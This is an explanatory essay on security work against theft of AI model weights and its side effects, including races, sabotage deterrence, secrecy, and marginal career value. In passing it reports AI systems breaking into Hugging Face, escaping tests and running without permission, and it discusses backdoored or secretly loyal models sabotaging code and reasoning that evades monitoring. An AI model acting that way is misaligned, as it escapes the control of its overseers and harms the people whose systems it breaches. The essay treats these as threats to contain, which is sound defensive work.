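*Peter Jordan's quick takes* compares two extreme worlds. In one, anybody can steal any trained model, so training one brings no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. In the other, theft is impossible, so the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate everyone else, which gives them all a huge incentive to race. Jordan thinks each step from the first world towards the second makes racing more attractive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that good security makes losing worse, because the loser can no longer count on stealing the winner's model. The post calls this effect plausible but doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

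In theory, better security could make winning an AI race much more valuable. Suppose a state values being the only one with the best AI at 100 units, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would soon steal the model. Winning is then worth only 10 units. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 50%, winning is worth 50 units.

But Jordan noticed that his own argument wrongly implies that nobody should be investing in AGI if security is as weak as most people think. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build it. This is probably because a company can earn a great deal before a stolen copy hurts it, especially if the thief is a state that wants the model for research or spying and doesn't sell it to the company's customers. Investors therefore don't seem to care much about theft, and somewhat better security probably won't make them much keener to invest. A government deciding whether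 to fund a crash programme might care more, since the whole purpose of the programme would be to have something its rival lacked.

The main reply is that theft also makes developers hurry. The LessWrong user tlevin imagines a developer that, at full speed, could reach superintelligence eight months after building its current model. A rival with a fifth as many chips steals that model. The rival would probably need 40 months to reach superintelligence, but the developer can't be sure of that and has to allow for as few as five. Without the theft, the rival would first need at least 12 months to build a similar model, on a cautious estimate, so the developer could count on 17 months. It could then spend more than half its computing power on safety or try to negotiate. Tlevin's five-month figure seems to cover only one of the two steps the rival has to take, but correcting it wouldn't change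 the 12 months that security adds.

Security can both make winning the AI race more valuable and lengthen the leader's lead, so its timing matters. Another participant in the same discussion described the worst order of events. A developer with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, China steals it, and the US government secures the company only afterwards. Later models are safe from theft, so winning is very valuable again, but most of the lead is gone.

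### Helping a company go faster

A security engineer at a frontier developer works for a company that is building the technology she worries about. If the company has promised not to release a model until its security reaches some standard, engineers who help it meet that standard remove a reason to wait. One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that developers without strong security ready would have to pause to install it, especially if progress was fast, and thought that such a pause might come too early to be most useful. Anthropic's record supports his doubt. When the company decided that its highest security standards might be impossible to meet alone, it turned them into recommendations for the industry and did not pause.

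*Implications of the AI security gap*, another LessWrong post, says that protection against states would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. The objection that security speeds developers up therefore applies most to SL1 and SL2, which hinder researchers little and protect the company's income, and least to SL5. Slowing one company also does less good than it seems to, because its competitors keep going and its own safety researchers lose time too.

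### Spies who bring good news

Another critic in tlevin's discussion thought races get worse when a country fears that its rival has a decisive model and can't find out by stealing it. In his example, two rivals are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. This fear makes each speed up, and each also speeds up in response to the other. He compared this to an arms race in which neither side can count the other's warheads, and guessed that the best outcome would be for the major nations to have access to competing models.

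tlevin answered that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, whereas stealing a model gives it the model, which can then help to build the next one. The critic agreed that this was an important argument against letting models spread.

Better information about a rival can make a developer either more or less careful. Suppose a developer cuts its safety tests whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival is well ahead. Without spies, it puts that chance at 30%, so it always cuts them. With perfect spies, it cuts them only when the rival really is well ahead, which is 30% of the time, so espionage helps. But espionage does harm if the developer's threshold is 40%, because it would never cut its tests without spies and would cut them 30% of the time with them.

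A spy doesn't need the weights to learn how advanced a rival is. A test score and a rough count of chips fit into one sentence, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't keep them secret, though strict compartmentalization and staff vetting might. Someone in the discussion suggested that a developer could also reassure its rivals by letting them query its model. The critic objected that the rivals couldn't be sure it was the developer's best model, or that the developer hadn't weakened it to deceive them.

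### Deterrence that depends on sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of the system. They could secretly spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, destroy its data centres. If both sides expect this, neither gains much by trying to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this temptation into a stable deterrent.

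The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can see a dangerous project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would require each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be capable enough of sabotaging it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies much the same assumptions, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing.

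Good security weakens both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists theft as something America's adversaries might try instead of a military strike. On that view, a state that can neither steal from a rival project nor quietly damage it must either accept its rival's lead or attack openly.

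*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, but it also calls for them to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which means guarding the weights. Up to a point, a developer can guard its weights and still be open to sabotage. For example, limiting the data that leaves a building doesn't make it harder to cut the building's power. But SL5 also calls for a disconnected network, signed code and trusted suppliers, which would keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. A developer also can't safely leave its training systems open so that rivals can slow it down, because someone who can spoil a training run may also be able to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

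The historical evidence is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, so states do attack projects that frighten them. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the attack on Iran's offline machines reportedly cost around a billion dollars. This suggests that a rich state could often attack even a very well-defended project without using missiles, though more slowly and at greater expense.

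*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Leaders with no experience of such systems will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction. Bombing data centres might not end a programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The paper also warns that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis. So better security probably adds little to the danger of war while AI companies are at about SL3 and nobody is close to superintelligence. The danger could grow much more if a government suddenly sealed off a project its rivals believed was nearly finished.

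### Who ends up with the power

If nobody can steal a model, its owner has more power over everyone else. tlevin accepts that if AI is unlikely to escape human control but people are likely to use it for coups or invasions, the world is probably safer with more AGI projects.

Theft is a poor way to get them, though. The most likely thief of a frontier model is another government, which would gain power over its own citizens without giving any to citizens of the country it stole from. Companies can share a model's abilities much more widely by selling access or publishing older weights, and good security doesn't prevent either. But good security does let the owner decide when to share, which is a worry if the owner is planning a coup.

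*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the government help companies would need to reach the highest security carries its own risks. A state that vets a company's staff, guards its buildings and inspects its networks would find it easier to take the company over. But the US government already has considerable power without doing any of this. In June 2026, an export control order was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models from all users.

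Some security work makes it harder to seize power. For example, two-person rules could stop an executive from secretly making a model loyal to him. It makes sense to adopt such rules before a government takes a large role, because afterwards the person who needs to be restrained may be an official.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security staff teach people to share less, which can keep critics and independent researchers from getting the information they need. tlevin thinks policy on catastrophic AI risk may come down to two requirements, transparency and security. He thinks that if a company has a model that could lead to one far beyond human ability within about a year, the public has a right to know the model exists and to see at least a redacted version of the company's argument that it is safe. He also thinks outside researchers should be able to test it.

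Being open about a model conflicts most with protecting it from theft when security is bad. A company that announces a model able to do nearly all the work of training its successor also tells thieves where to look. Better protection of the weights would therefore make it safer to be open about the model. One reader preferred that governments instead post inspectors inside the companies and keep the companies' progress classified.

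An older argument supports keeping even the existence of an ability secret. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that once people know something is achievable, another group is much more likely to achieve it. This is a good reason to be careful about announcing, say, a new way of breaking encryption, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide almost any alarming test result.

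Weights are the easiest secret to separate from what the public needs to know, and Brundage also singles them out as a good thing to protect. A critic could learn almost nothing from trillions of numbers about whether a company is behaving responsibly, and a report that a model broke out of a test does little to help someone copy its weights. Algorithmic insights are harder to separate from what the public needs to know. If a new design makes a model's reasoning difficult to monitor, outsiders have a strong interest in knowing about it, but the company has a strong commercial reason to keep the design secret.

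### The dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI didn't link the firings to METR or to the break-in.

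Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
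- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and believed that senior leaders supported the work.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

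They also deny leaking information to a news site that had reported on a supposedly less monitorable design behind OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and the three have an interest in how people see them. But their account is more specific and includes some awkward facts, such as the opened email. OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear conflicts with the letter's claim that OpenAI was still writing some of them. Wang's case, if she describes it correctly, is partly an ordinary security failure, because somebody should have removed access that an employee no longer needed. Neither side says that anyone endangered a model's weights.

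The firings could discourage scrutiny even if all three were justified, since employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will tell auditors less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Sam Altman's promise in September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI denies abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

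Written rules would improve both security and openness. They could specify who the auditors are, what each may see, and who can approve an exception and how quickly. Staff would then have less need to improvise when handling sensitive documents, and a company would find it harder to call a disclosure a breach after the fact.

### Which work has the fewest side effects

Chaver's shortlist of neglected problems covers several different kinds of work. The table lists them separately, adds the division of research into compartments, and gives a rough judgement of the side effects of each.

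| Work | Likely side effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Makes a lead more valuable and removes theft as an alternative to attack | Moderate |
| Dividing research into compartments | Hides progress from rivals and safety problems from critics | High |
| Protecting models and training data from tampering | Takes away a rival's quieter options for sabotage | Low to moderate |
| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | Gives developers or governments more say over who has them | Moderate |
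| Containing and monitoring untrusted AI systems | May let a company use models it would otherwise have held back | Low to moderate |
| Verifying how others use their chips | Gives governments more power to inspect | Low |

Verification work has the fewest harmful side effects because it can openly give rivals some of the reassurance they would otherwise get from spying. But it does little good until governments want an agreement, so it isn't necessarily the most valuable work. Protecting model weights has more side effects but could help sooner. The people doing it can avoid some of the harm by relying mainly on measures that stop copying, such as limits on outgoing data and on who can access the weights, and by resisting attempts to extend the same secrecy to test results and accidents.

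## How much one more security worker adds

Even security work with few side effects is a poor use of a career if it would have gone just as well without the person doing it. What one more worker adds depends on how many people are already working on the problem, what companies would pay for anyway, who else would take the job, and how soon AI could do it.

### About 120 people

Chaver has published the most useful headcount. She estimated that about 120 people had done significant work with existential risk in mind on her shortlisted problems. Many did it alongside other things, so she put the full-time equivalent at perhaps 40 to 60 people. To get these figures, she listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects.

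| Area | Estimated contributors | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and methods from theft | 30–40 | Yes |
| Protecting models and training data from tampering | 30–50 | Yes |
| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | 2–10 | Yes |
| Verifying how others use their chips | 20–30 | Yes |
| Using untrusted AI systems safely | 5–15 | Yes |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 | Yes |
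| Securing code that AI writes | 120–150 | No |
| Securing critical infrastructure against AI attacks | 150–200 | No |
| Proving where images and documents come from | 150–200 | No |

The whole shortlist therefore has about as many people as one of the better-staffed areas. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished research. She could have missed a lot, because intelligence agencies and companies keep much of their work in this field secret. Anyone who works on two of the problems may also have been counted twice.

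The figures are also getting old. Chaver published them between November 2025 and mid-February 2026, before Claude Mythos and the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Both companies have since done more to contain their models, so the estimate of one to five people working to stop AI systems that run without permission is probably too low now.

Chaver found 30 to 40 people protecting weights and methods. That can't include everyone who protects weights, because the large developers advertised more than 300 security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in three years. She was counting people who advance the field, and many more keep existing systems safe from day to day.

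The developers don't seem to publish the size of their security teams. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Head of Security Risk* describes a team of four to six engineers, but the company has other security teams. When Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets to run its security, The Stack reported that the company was also recruiting for incident response, cloud security and other specialities. A reasonable guess is that the leading developers employ several hundred security staff between them, and that the total exceeds 1,000 if it includes the people at cloud companies who protect the same models.

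An engineer at an AI developer may be joining a field of about 50 people if she designs ways to run untrusted AI systems safely, or a workforce of 1,000 if she manages laptops.

A field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Chaver accepts that some other parts of AI safety may be smaller and just as important, and that a superintelligent AI might get past any protection. But she argues that security problems are better defined than most problems in AI safety, that many of the techniques already exist, and that the work matters most if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment.

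### What companies will pay for

An AI developer has an obvious reason to protect its models' weights, which are among its most valuable possessions, and it can afford to. Anthropic has advertised a security job with base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 a year, plus shares. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A thousand security engineers at $400,000 each would cost $400 million a year, or about 0.3% of the money it has left.

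This is a good argument against treating ordinary security at a rich developer as neglected. If the company wants badly configured servers fixed, it can afford to hire someone, so an altruist who takes the job mostly saves it recruiting effort.

The argument is weaker for protection against states, because salaries are the smaller part of the cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If strict security made that spending a tenth less productive, the company would lose the equivalent of $4 billion a year, ten times the pay of the thousand engineers. Mowshowitz infers from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this may readily hire security staff but resist rules that slow its researchers.

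The company also bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, as an invented example, that theft by a state would cost a developer $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $500 billion, and that a $1 billion security measure would reduce the chance of such a theft by 10 percentage points. The measure would be worth $50 billion to everyone else but only $500 million to the company, so the company would refuse to buy it.

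The gap is probably widest for the thieves that society has most reason to fear. If a criminal demands a ransom or a competitor takes customers, the company bears the loss. A state that uses a stolen model for secret weapons research might hardly affect the company's sales. The think tank IFP argues more generally that industry doesn't have enough incentive to solve some of the risks from more capable AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* applies this argument to SL5, which by its estimate could take five years of research and a massive investment.

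The December ratings fit this account. After years of hiring, OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3, which stops the thieves who would hurt them commercially. But they might also be at that level because they wanted much better protection and found it too difficult, so the ratings don't prove that incentives are the cause.

80,000 Hours expects commercial demand to rise as new policies take effect. It describes security as a crowded market in which very few firms work on AI control or defence against states. Chaver wants more start-ups but warns that what customers will buy now can be far from what SL5 needs.

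Someone can also do a lot of good by making protection cheaper. If an engineer found a way to provide the $1 billion measure in the example for $400 million, the company would buy it out of self-interest, and so might its competitors. She could do this from outside the company, even if no one there shared her concerns.

Chaver describes a case that went roughly like this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a small think tank, was the first to publicly promote verifying the location of chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Nvidia might have done so anyway, but if the think tank brought the feature forward by even a year, a few people achieved something that no developer would have paid them to do.

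### Whether the next candidate would do as well

Suppose an engineer would do ten units of useful work a year in a job at a developer, and the runner-up would do eight. If the runner-up goes to a bank instead, the engineer adds only two units. But if the runner-up goes to a second developer and fills a similar job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the two developers get 18 units between them, compared with eight without the engineer. She adds ten units, even though the first developer could easily have replaced her.

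How much one more security worker adds depends first on whether good people or good jobs are scarcer. Good people are probably scarcer at AI developers, at least for senior work, since the companies have plenty of money and keep advertising jobs. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior talent, so if a junior applicant doesn't take a job, someone nearly as good is more likely to be available. High pay also attracts strong candidates from elsewhere, and a company that can hire Netflix's former security chief probably has good runners-up for many of its jobs.

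Security jobs seem scarcer outside the AI developers. Policy researchers have proposed many security measures, but Chaver finds that the organisations that should turn these into working technology are underdeveloped or, in many cases, don't exist. An extra applicant can't do much about that, but someone who founds such an organisation creates jobs for others. Open Philanthropy's failed search in 2018 is weak evidence about this job market, because it was for one very unusual adviser.

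A security worker's concern about catastrophe matters more when her job gives her more to decide. Much of the work is the same whatever she believes. For example, an engineer replaces a leaked password the same way whether she worries about human extinction or the company's share price.

Beliefs matter more in a job like head of security risk at Anthropic, which is the central point for sorting and measuring risks across the company. Someone who thinks mainly about fines and lost sales might rank a gap in privacy compliance above a 1% chance that a state steals the model weights, while someone worried about catastrophe would probably reverse the order. Superiors could overrule either ranking, which makes the choice of hire matter less, but they can't correct for a danger that nobody has reported to them.

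Concern about AI risk can't replace security skill, which takes much longer to teach than an understanding of catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June, they needed to take the alarm seriously, and a conscientious professional with no opinion on AI risk might have done so.

As a rough judgement, someone in a routine job at a large developer might add a tenth or a fifth of what she appears to contribute. Someone with a rare skill, or who starts work that nobody else was going to do, might add nearly all of it. Half is a reasonable figure for a fairly senior person who has some choice about which dangers to address.

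### Whether AI will do the work first

A person who starts learning security now might need four or five years to become really useful against sophisticated attackers. By then AI may be doing much of what she has learned to do.

AI has already transformed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. This used to be extremely slow. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code but took experts years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work, done with a company called Theorem, took a few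 weeks.

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crashes it. These tests can find crashes but can't rule out others. The researchers turned the tests into general claims, for example that a program will finish normally on every input below a certain size. Claude then wrote proofs of these claims, and a program called Rocq checked each step. Claude also fixed some of the bugs it found.

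The proofs are impressive but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of chip that few data centres use. They also don't rule out other kinds of bug, such as a library giving one user's password to another without crashing.

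People still have to decide what to prove and whether the mathematical description matches the real system. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody needs to review the proofs themselves, but that a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the proof checker could make them worthless. He estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, which is far too much for the old system of expert review.

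Tolmach and Klaus show how a correct proof can be useless. In an example they take from Cornish and colleagues' *FaithformBench*, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated the claim into formal language but specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

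Real programs raise the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which leading models described existing software in a formal language. The descriptions scored almost 100% for grammar but only about 46% for matching what the software did. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers still need experts, but their examples are specific and others can check them.

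If a developer wants to protect its weights with proofs about its software, someone has to choose the property to prove, perhaps that no program can send out more than a certain amount of data a day. That person also has to notice what the proof leaves out, since most of the 38 attack routes RAND listed aren't software flaws of the kind these proofs rule out.

So far, AI has created security work as well as removing it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. The six outside firms Anthropic uses to check them had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. Anthropic says it hasn't reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

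This backlog is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it seems. About 91% of the flaws people checked were real, so maintainers might reasonably start to trust the AI's findings without human review, and AI can also write many of the fixes.

Something similar is happening inside AI developers. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and that Claude wrote about 80% of the code the company merged. Security checks had to speed up too. If AI did 90% of the checking on each piece of code, people would still have 80% of their former workload, because there would be eight times as much code (8 × 10%). If AI did 99%, they would have 8%. A small improvement in what AI can do alone could therefore remove most of the jobs in code review.

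The companies are still hiring people to work with these tools. Anthropic is advertising for a senior engineer (*Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*) to join a team that is rebuilding its work around automation. In November OpenAI announced that outside researchers from the firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its own defences. Both companies are looking for people who already know a lot about security, so these examples offer beginners little encouragement.

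Developers should be slowest to automate the checking of AI itself. If a model might be sabotaging its developer's code, another copy of it would be a poor reviewer, since both copies could have the same flaw or secret loyalty. A weaker model that the developer trusts could do some of the reviewing, but people would have to decide how far to trust it. However, developers in a hurry may automate this work too early and eliminate jobs that are still needed.

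Timing reduces the value of starting from scratch even if AI doesn't take every job. Suppose half the danger comes before a newcomer is ready, and there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing nearly all the useful work by then. Her expected contribution is then a quarter of what it would be if she had the same skills today. An experienced engineer who can start next month avoids both losses.

### Putting numbers on one person

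Chaver doesn't estimate how much one more worker reduces the risk of catastrophe, and there seems to be no published estimate elsewhere. A simple formula at least shows what such an estimate would depend on:

benefit = P × r × m

P is the chance of a catastrophe that happens through a security failure, r is the share of that risk that a well-run security effort could remove, and m is one person's share of that effort, after allowing for what would have happened without her. All the values below are invented.

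First take a broad effort in which 1,000 people, including the developers' own security staff, could together remove a fifth of a 2% risk. Half of what the new worker does would have happened anyway:

2% × 20% × (1/1,000 × 0.5) = 2 in a million

Now take a narrow effort of 50 people, close to Chaver's full-time estimate, on problems that companies wouldn't pay to solve. It can remove only a twentieth of the risk, but each person has a much larger share of it:

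2% × 5% × (1/50 × 0.5) = 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, these figures are equivalent to saving 16,000 and 80,000 lives on average. Both numbers would be a tenth as large if the catastrophe killed a tenth as many people.

The difference between the two cases comes from the size of the effort. Moving from the broad effort to the narrow one makes r four times smaller but m 20 times larger, so the result is five times larger. It is easy to mix the two cases by accident. Combining the 20% from the broad effort with the 50 people from the narrow one would give 40 in a million, but that credits 50 people with the work of 1,000.

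The other inputs could easily reverse the order.

| Case | P | r | m | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad effort | 2% | 20% | 1/1,000 × 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| Narrow effort | 2% | 5% | 1/50 × 0.5 | 10 in a million |
| Narrow effort, but the runner-up is nearly as good | 2% | 5% | 1/50 × 0.1 | 2 in a million |
| Narrow effort, but attackers mostly find another way | 2% | 0.5% | 1/50 × 0.5 | 1 in a million |
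| Narrow effort, but the total risk is lower | 0.2% | 5% | 1/50 × 0.5 | 1 in a million |

A job applicant can learn something about m by asking an employer how long the job has been open and who else might take it. P and r are much harder for her to estimate, and experts disagree widely about them. P matters little when she is choosing between two security jobs that address the same risk, because it is the same for both, but it matters a great deal when she is comparing security with work on pandemics.

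### Average and marginal value

Dividing the total benefit by the number of workers gives the average value of a worker, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal value, which is how much the next worker would add. This is usually less than the average, because earlier workers have taken the most promising problems. If the total benefit grew with the square root of the number of workers, for example, the 51st would add about half the average, and the narrow estimate would fall from 10 in a million to about 5 in a million.

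A few people may also account for much of the average value of past work in the field. Chaver says RAND's study of model weight security became a voluntary industry standard. That success raises the average, but a new worker can no longer write the first such study.

One more worker could also add more than this suggests. Some projects, such as building a data centre that can keep out state hackers, do almost no good until they are complete. Suppose that 50 people are working on such a project and will fail without more help, and that the total number needed is equally likely to be anything from 51 to 100. The next worker then has a 1 in 50 chance of making the project succeed, which is the same share as in the narrow estimate, with no reduction for diminishing returns. But if the project needs 300 people and only 60 will ever join, the next worker adds nothing.

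### When the answer is negative

The formula leaves out harm, such as a faster race or a greater danger of war. Adding it takes two more quantities. Q is the chance of a catastrophe through one of these other routes, and s is the proportion by which the whole security effort would raise that chance:

net benefit = (P × r − Q × s) × m

In the narrow case, P × r is 0.1 percentage points. If Q is 5%, an increase of only a fiftieth, to 5.1%, would cancel the whole benefit. If the effort raised Q to 5.15%, the new worker would increase the total risk by 5 in a million.

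Nobody can measure Q or s precisely enough to rule this out, though s should be close to zero for some work, such as checking that a test environment has no internet connection. The factor m changes only the size of the result, not whether it is good or bad, so someone who is hard to replace does more good in a useful job and more harm in one that makes the world more dangerous.

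## Which jobs matter most and who suits them

A security worker's influence depends largely on where she works. An engineer at a frontier developer can, within a month, change how that company stores its model weights, but not how other companies do. A researcher at RAND can't change any company's storage directly, but can set a security target that every developer uses.

### Inside a developer

Much of the security work at an AI developer is controlling which people and programs can access what. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes systems that issue and regularly replace keys for people and machines. The engineer would also protect the process that turns code into running software, so that nobody can insert a malicious component.

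Anthropic advertises a more experimental role, *Security Labs Engineer*, with projects that last about six months. In one, the engineer builds an extremely isolated mock research environment, asks researchers to do their normal work there, and records what breaks. Another tests whether researchers could do all their work through an interface, without ever handling the model weights. A third explores whether zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could prove which model is running. Anthropic expects some of these projects to fail.

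Working on the isolation project may be one of the most valuable jobs in the field, because a developer that doesn't know how much SL5 measures would slow its research has an excuse to put them off. Only someone inside the company can measure this on its real research, though the company may not share the result.

Developers also hire people to treat AI as a possible attacker. In May 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a research job at OpenAI that involved working out how an AI agent might behave as an insider threat and testing defences against it. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

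### Research and standards

RAND hires residents to build threat models, which set out who might attack an AI system and how. According to RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident*, they may also analyse policy or write software that measures how well AI can hack.

The SL5 Task Force's work is closer to engineering. The group plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers this year, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs participants with mentors. Tasks include testing the data centre's physical components on site, finding trustworthy suppliers, designing simple custom hardware, and measuring how a disconnected network affects researchers' productivity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, suppliers and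 staff, so people who have never trained a model can contribute.

Such a group can share what it learns with every developer, which an employee of a single developer usually can't. But the group can't make any developer adopt its standard.

### Government, start-ups and policy advice

Government institutes can compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, as the British and American institutes did when they tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. The American institute, CAISI, also has an agent security team that looks for vulnerabilities in AI systems and writes guidelines for securing them.

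A start-up can sell the same protection to several developers. Halcyon Futures, which supports new organisations, wants founders to work on securing model weights, highly secure computing for AI, and monitoring large groups of chips, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. Chaver suggests that a nonprofit could instead develop technology and give it away, or a consultancy could build prototypes to order. Either might suit work on SL5 better, because a start-up has to make what customers will buy now.

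A policy adviser may affect the rules for every company, although the job doesn't involve securing systems directly. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Daniel Reichert, who designed cryptographic systems at LinkedIn before going to work for Senator Ron Wyden. Someone with that background might notice that California's SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only after it has hurt someone.

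80,000 Hours also lists grantmaking, where it says employers struggle to hire. Applicants need to understand the problems but don't need grantmaking experience.

### Chaver's five problems

Chaver's shortlist has five problems, although her headcount splits the first into theft and tampering.

- **Protecting models** from people who would steal or alter them.
- **Controlling who can use dangerous abilities**, for example by checking customers' identities or building limits into chips.
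- **Verifying how others use their chips**, including making sure that nobody has tampered with the tools that do the checking.
- **Using untrusted AI workers safely**, for example by giving each one only narrow permissions and monitoring what it does.
- **Preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission**, which requires tight control of networks and a plan for what to do when something gets out.

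She thinks AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), testing AI's hacking ability, and protecting critical infrastructure are important but relatively well funded and staffed, so she doesn't recommend them as top priorities.

80,000 Hours partly disagrees, since it lists red-teaming among the most useful skills and testing new models' hacking ability among the valuable kinds of work. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Chaver does want more people who can test new defences by attacking a data centre the way a leading intelligence agency would. Very few people can do that, while plenty can try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

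The people she finds scarcest are mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security agencies. She also wants engineers who know the hardware and systems that AI runs on, people who can write standards or persuade companies and officials to adopt them, and founders. Academic security researchers and experts in formal verification would be useful too.

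Chaver advises people to choose a problem that fits their background, so someone who knows hardware would work on protecting data centres rather than start writing monitoring software. A wrong choice isn't a serious setback, because the problems share many techniques and someone whose project fails can move to another.

### Why security experience comes first

80,000 Hours says that the AI knowledge a security engineer needs is mostly conceptual, and that engineers can teach it to themselves or learn it on the job. Security depends more on a habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes years of practice. AI researchers can also miss existing security knowledge. Early work on AI control, for example, overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, already an established security technique.

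The AI Security Bootcamp, a short training programme, has taught security to AI specialists and AI to security specialists. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) offered AI researchers and engineers a four-week course in London on the basics of security. *Applications open: AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* (2026) describes the next course, which was for security professionals with at least five years' experience and required no background in AI. It lasted seven days, plus preparatory study. The organisers evidently thought a week was enough to give professionals a useful start, though the two courses had different aims, so their lengths don't show how hard each subject is.

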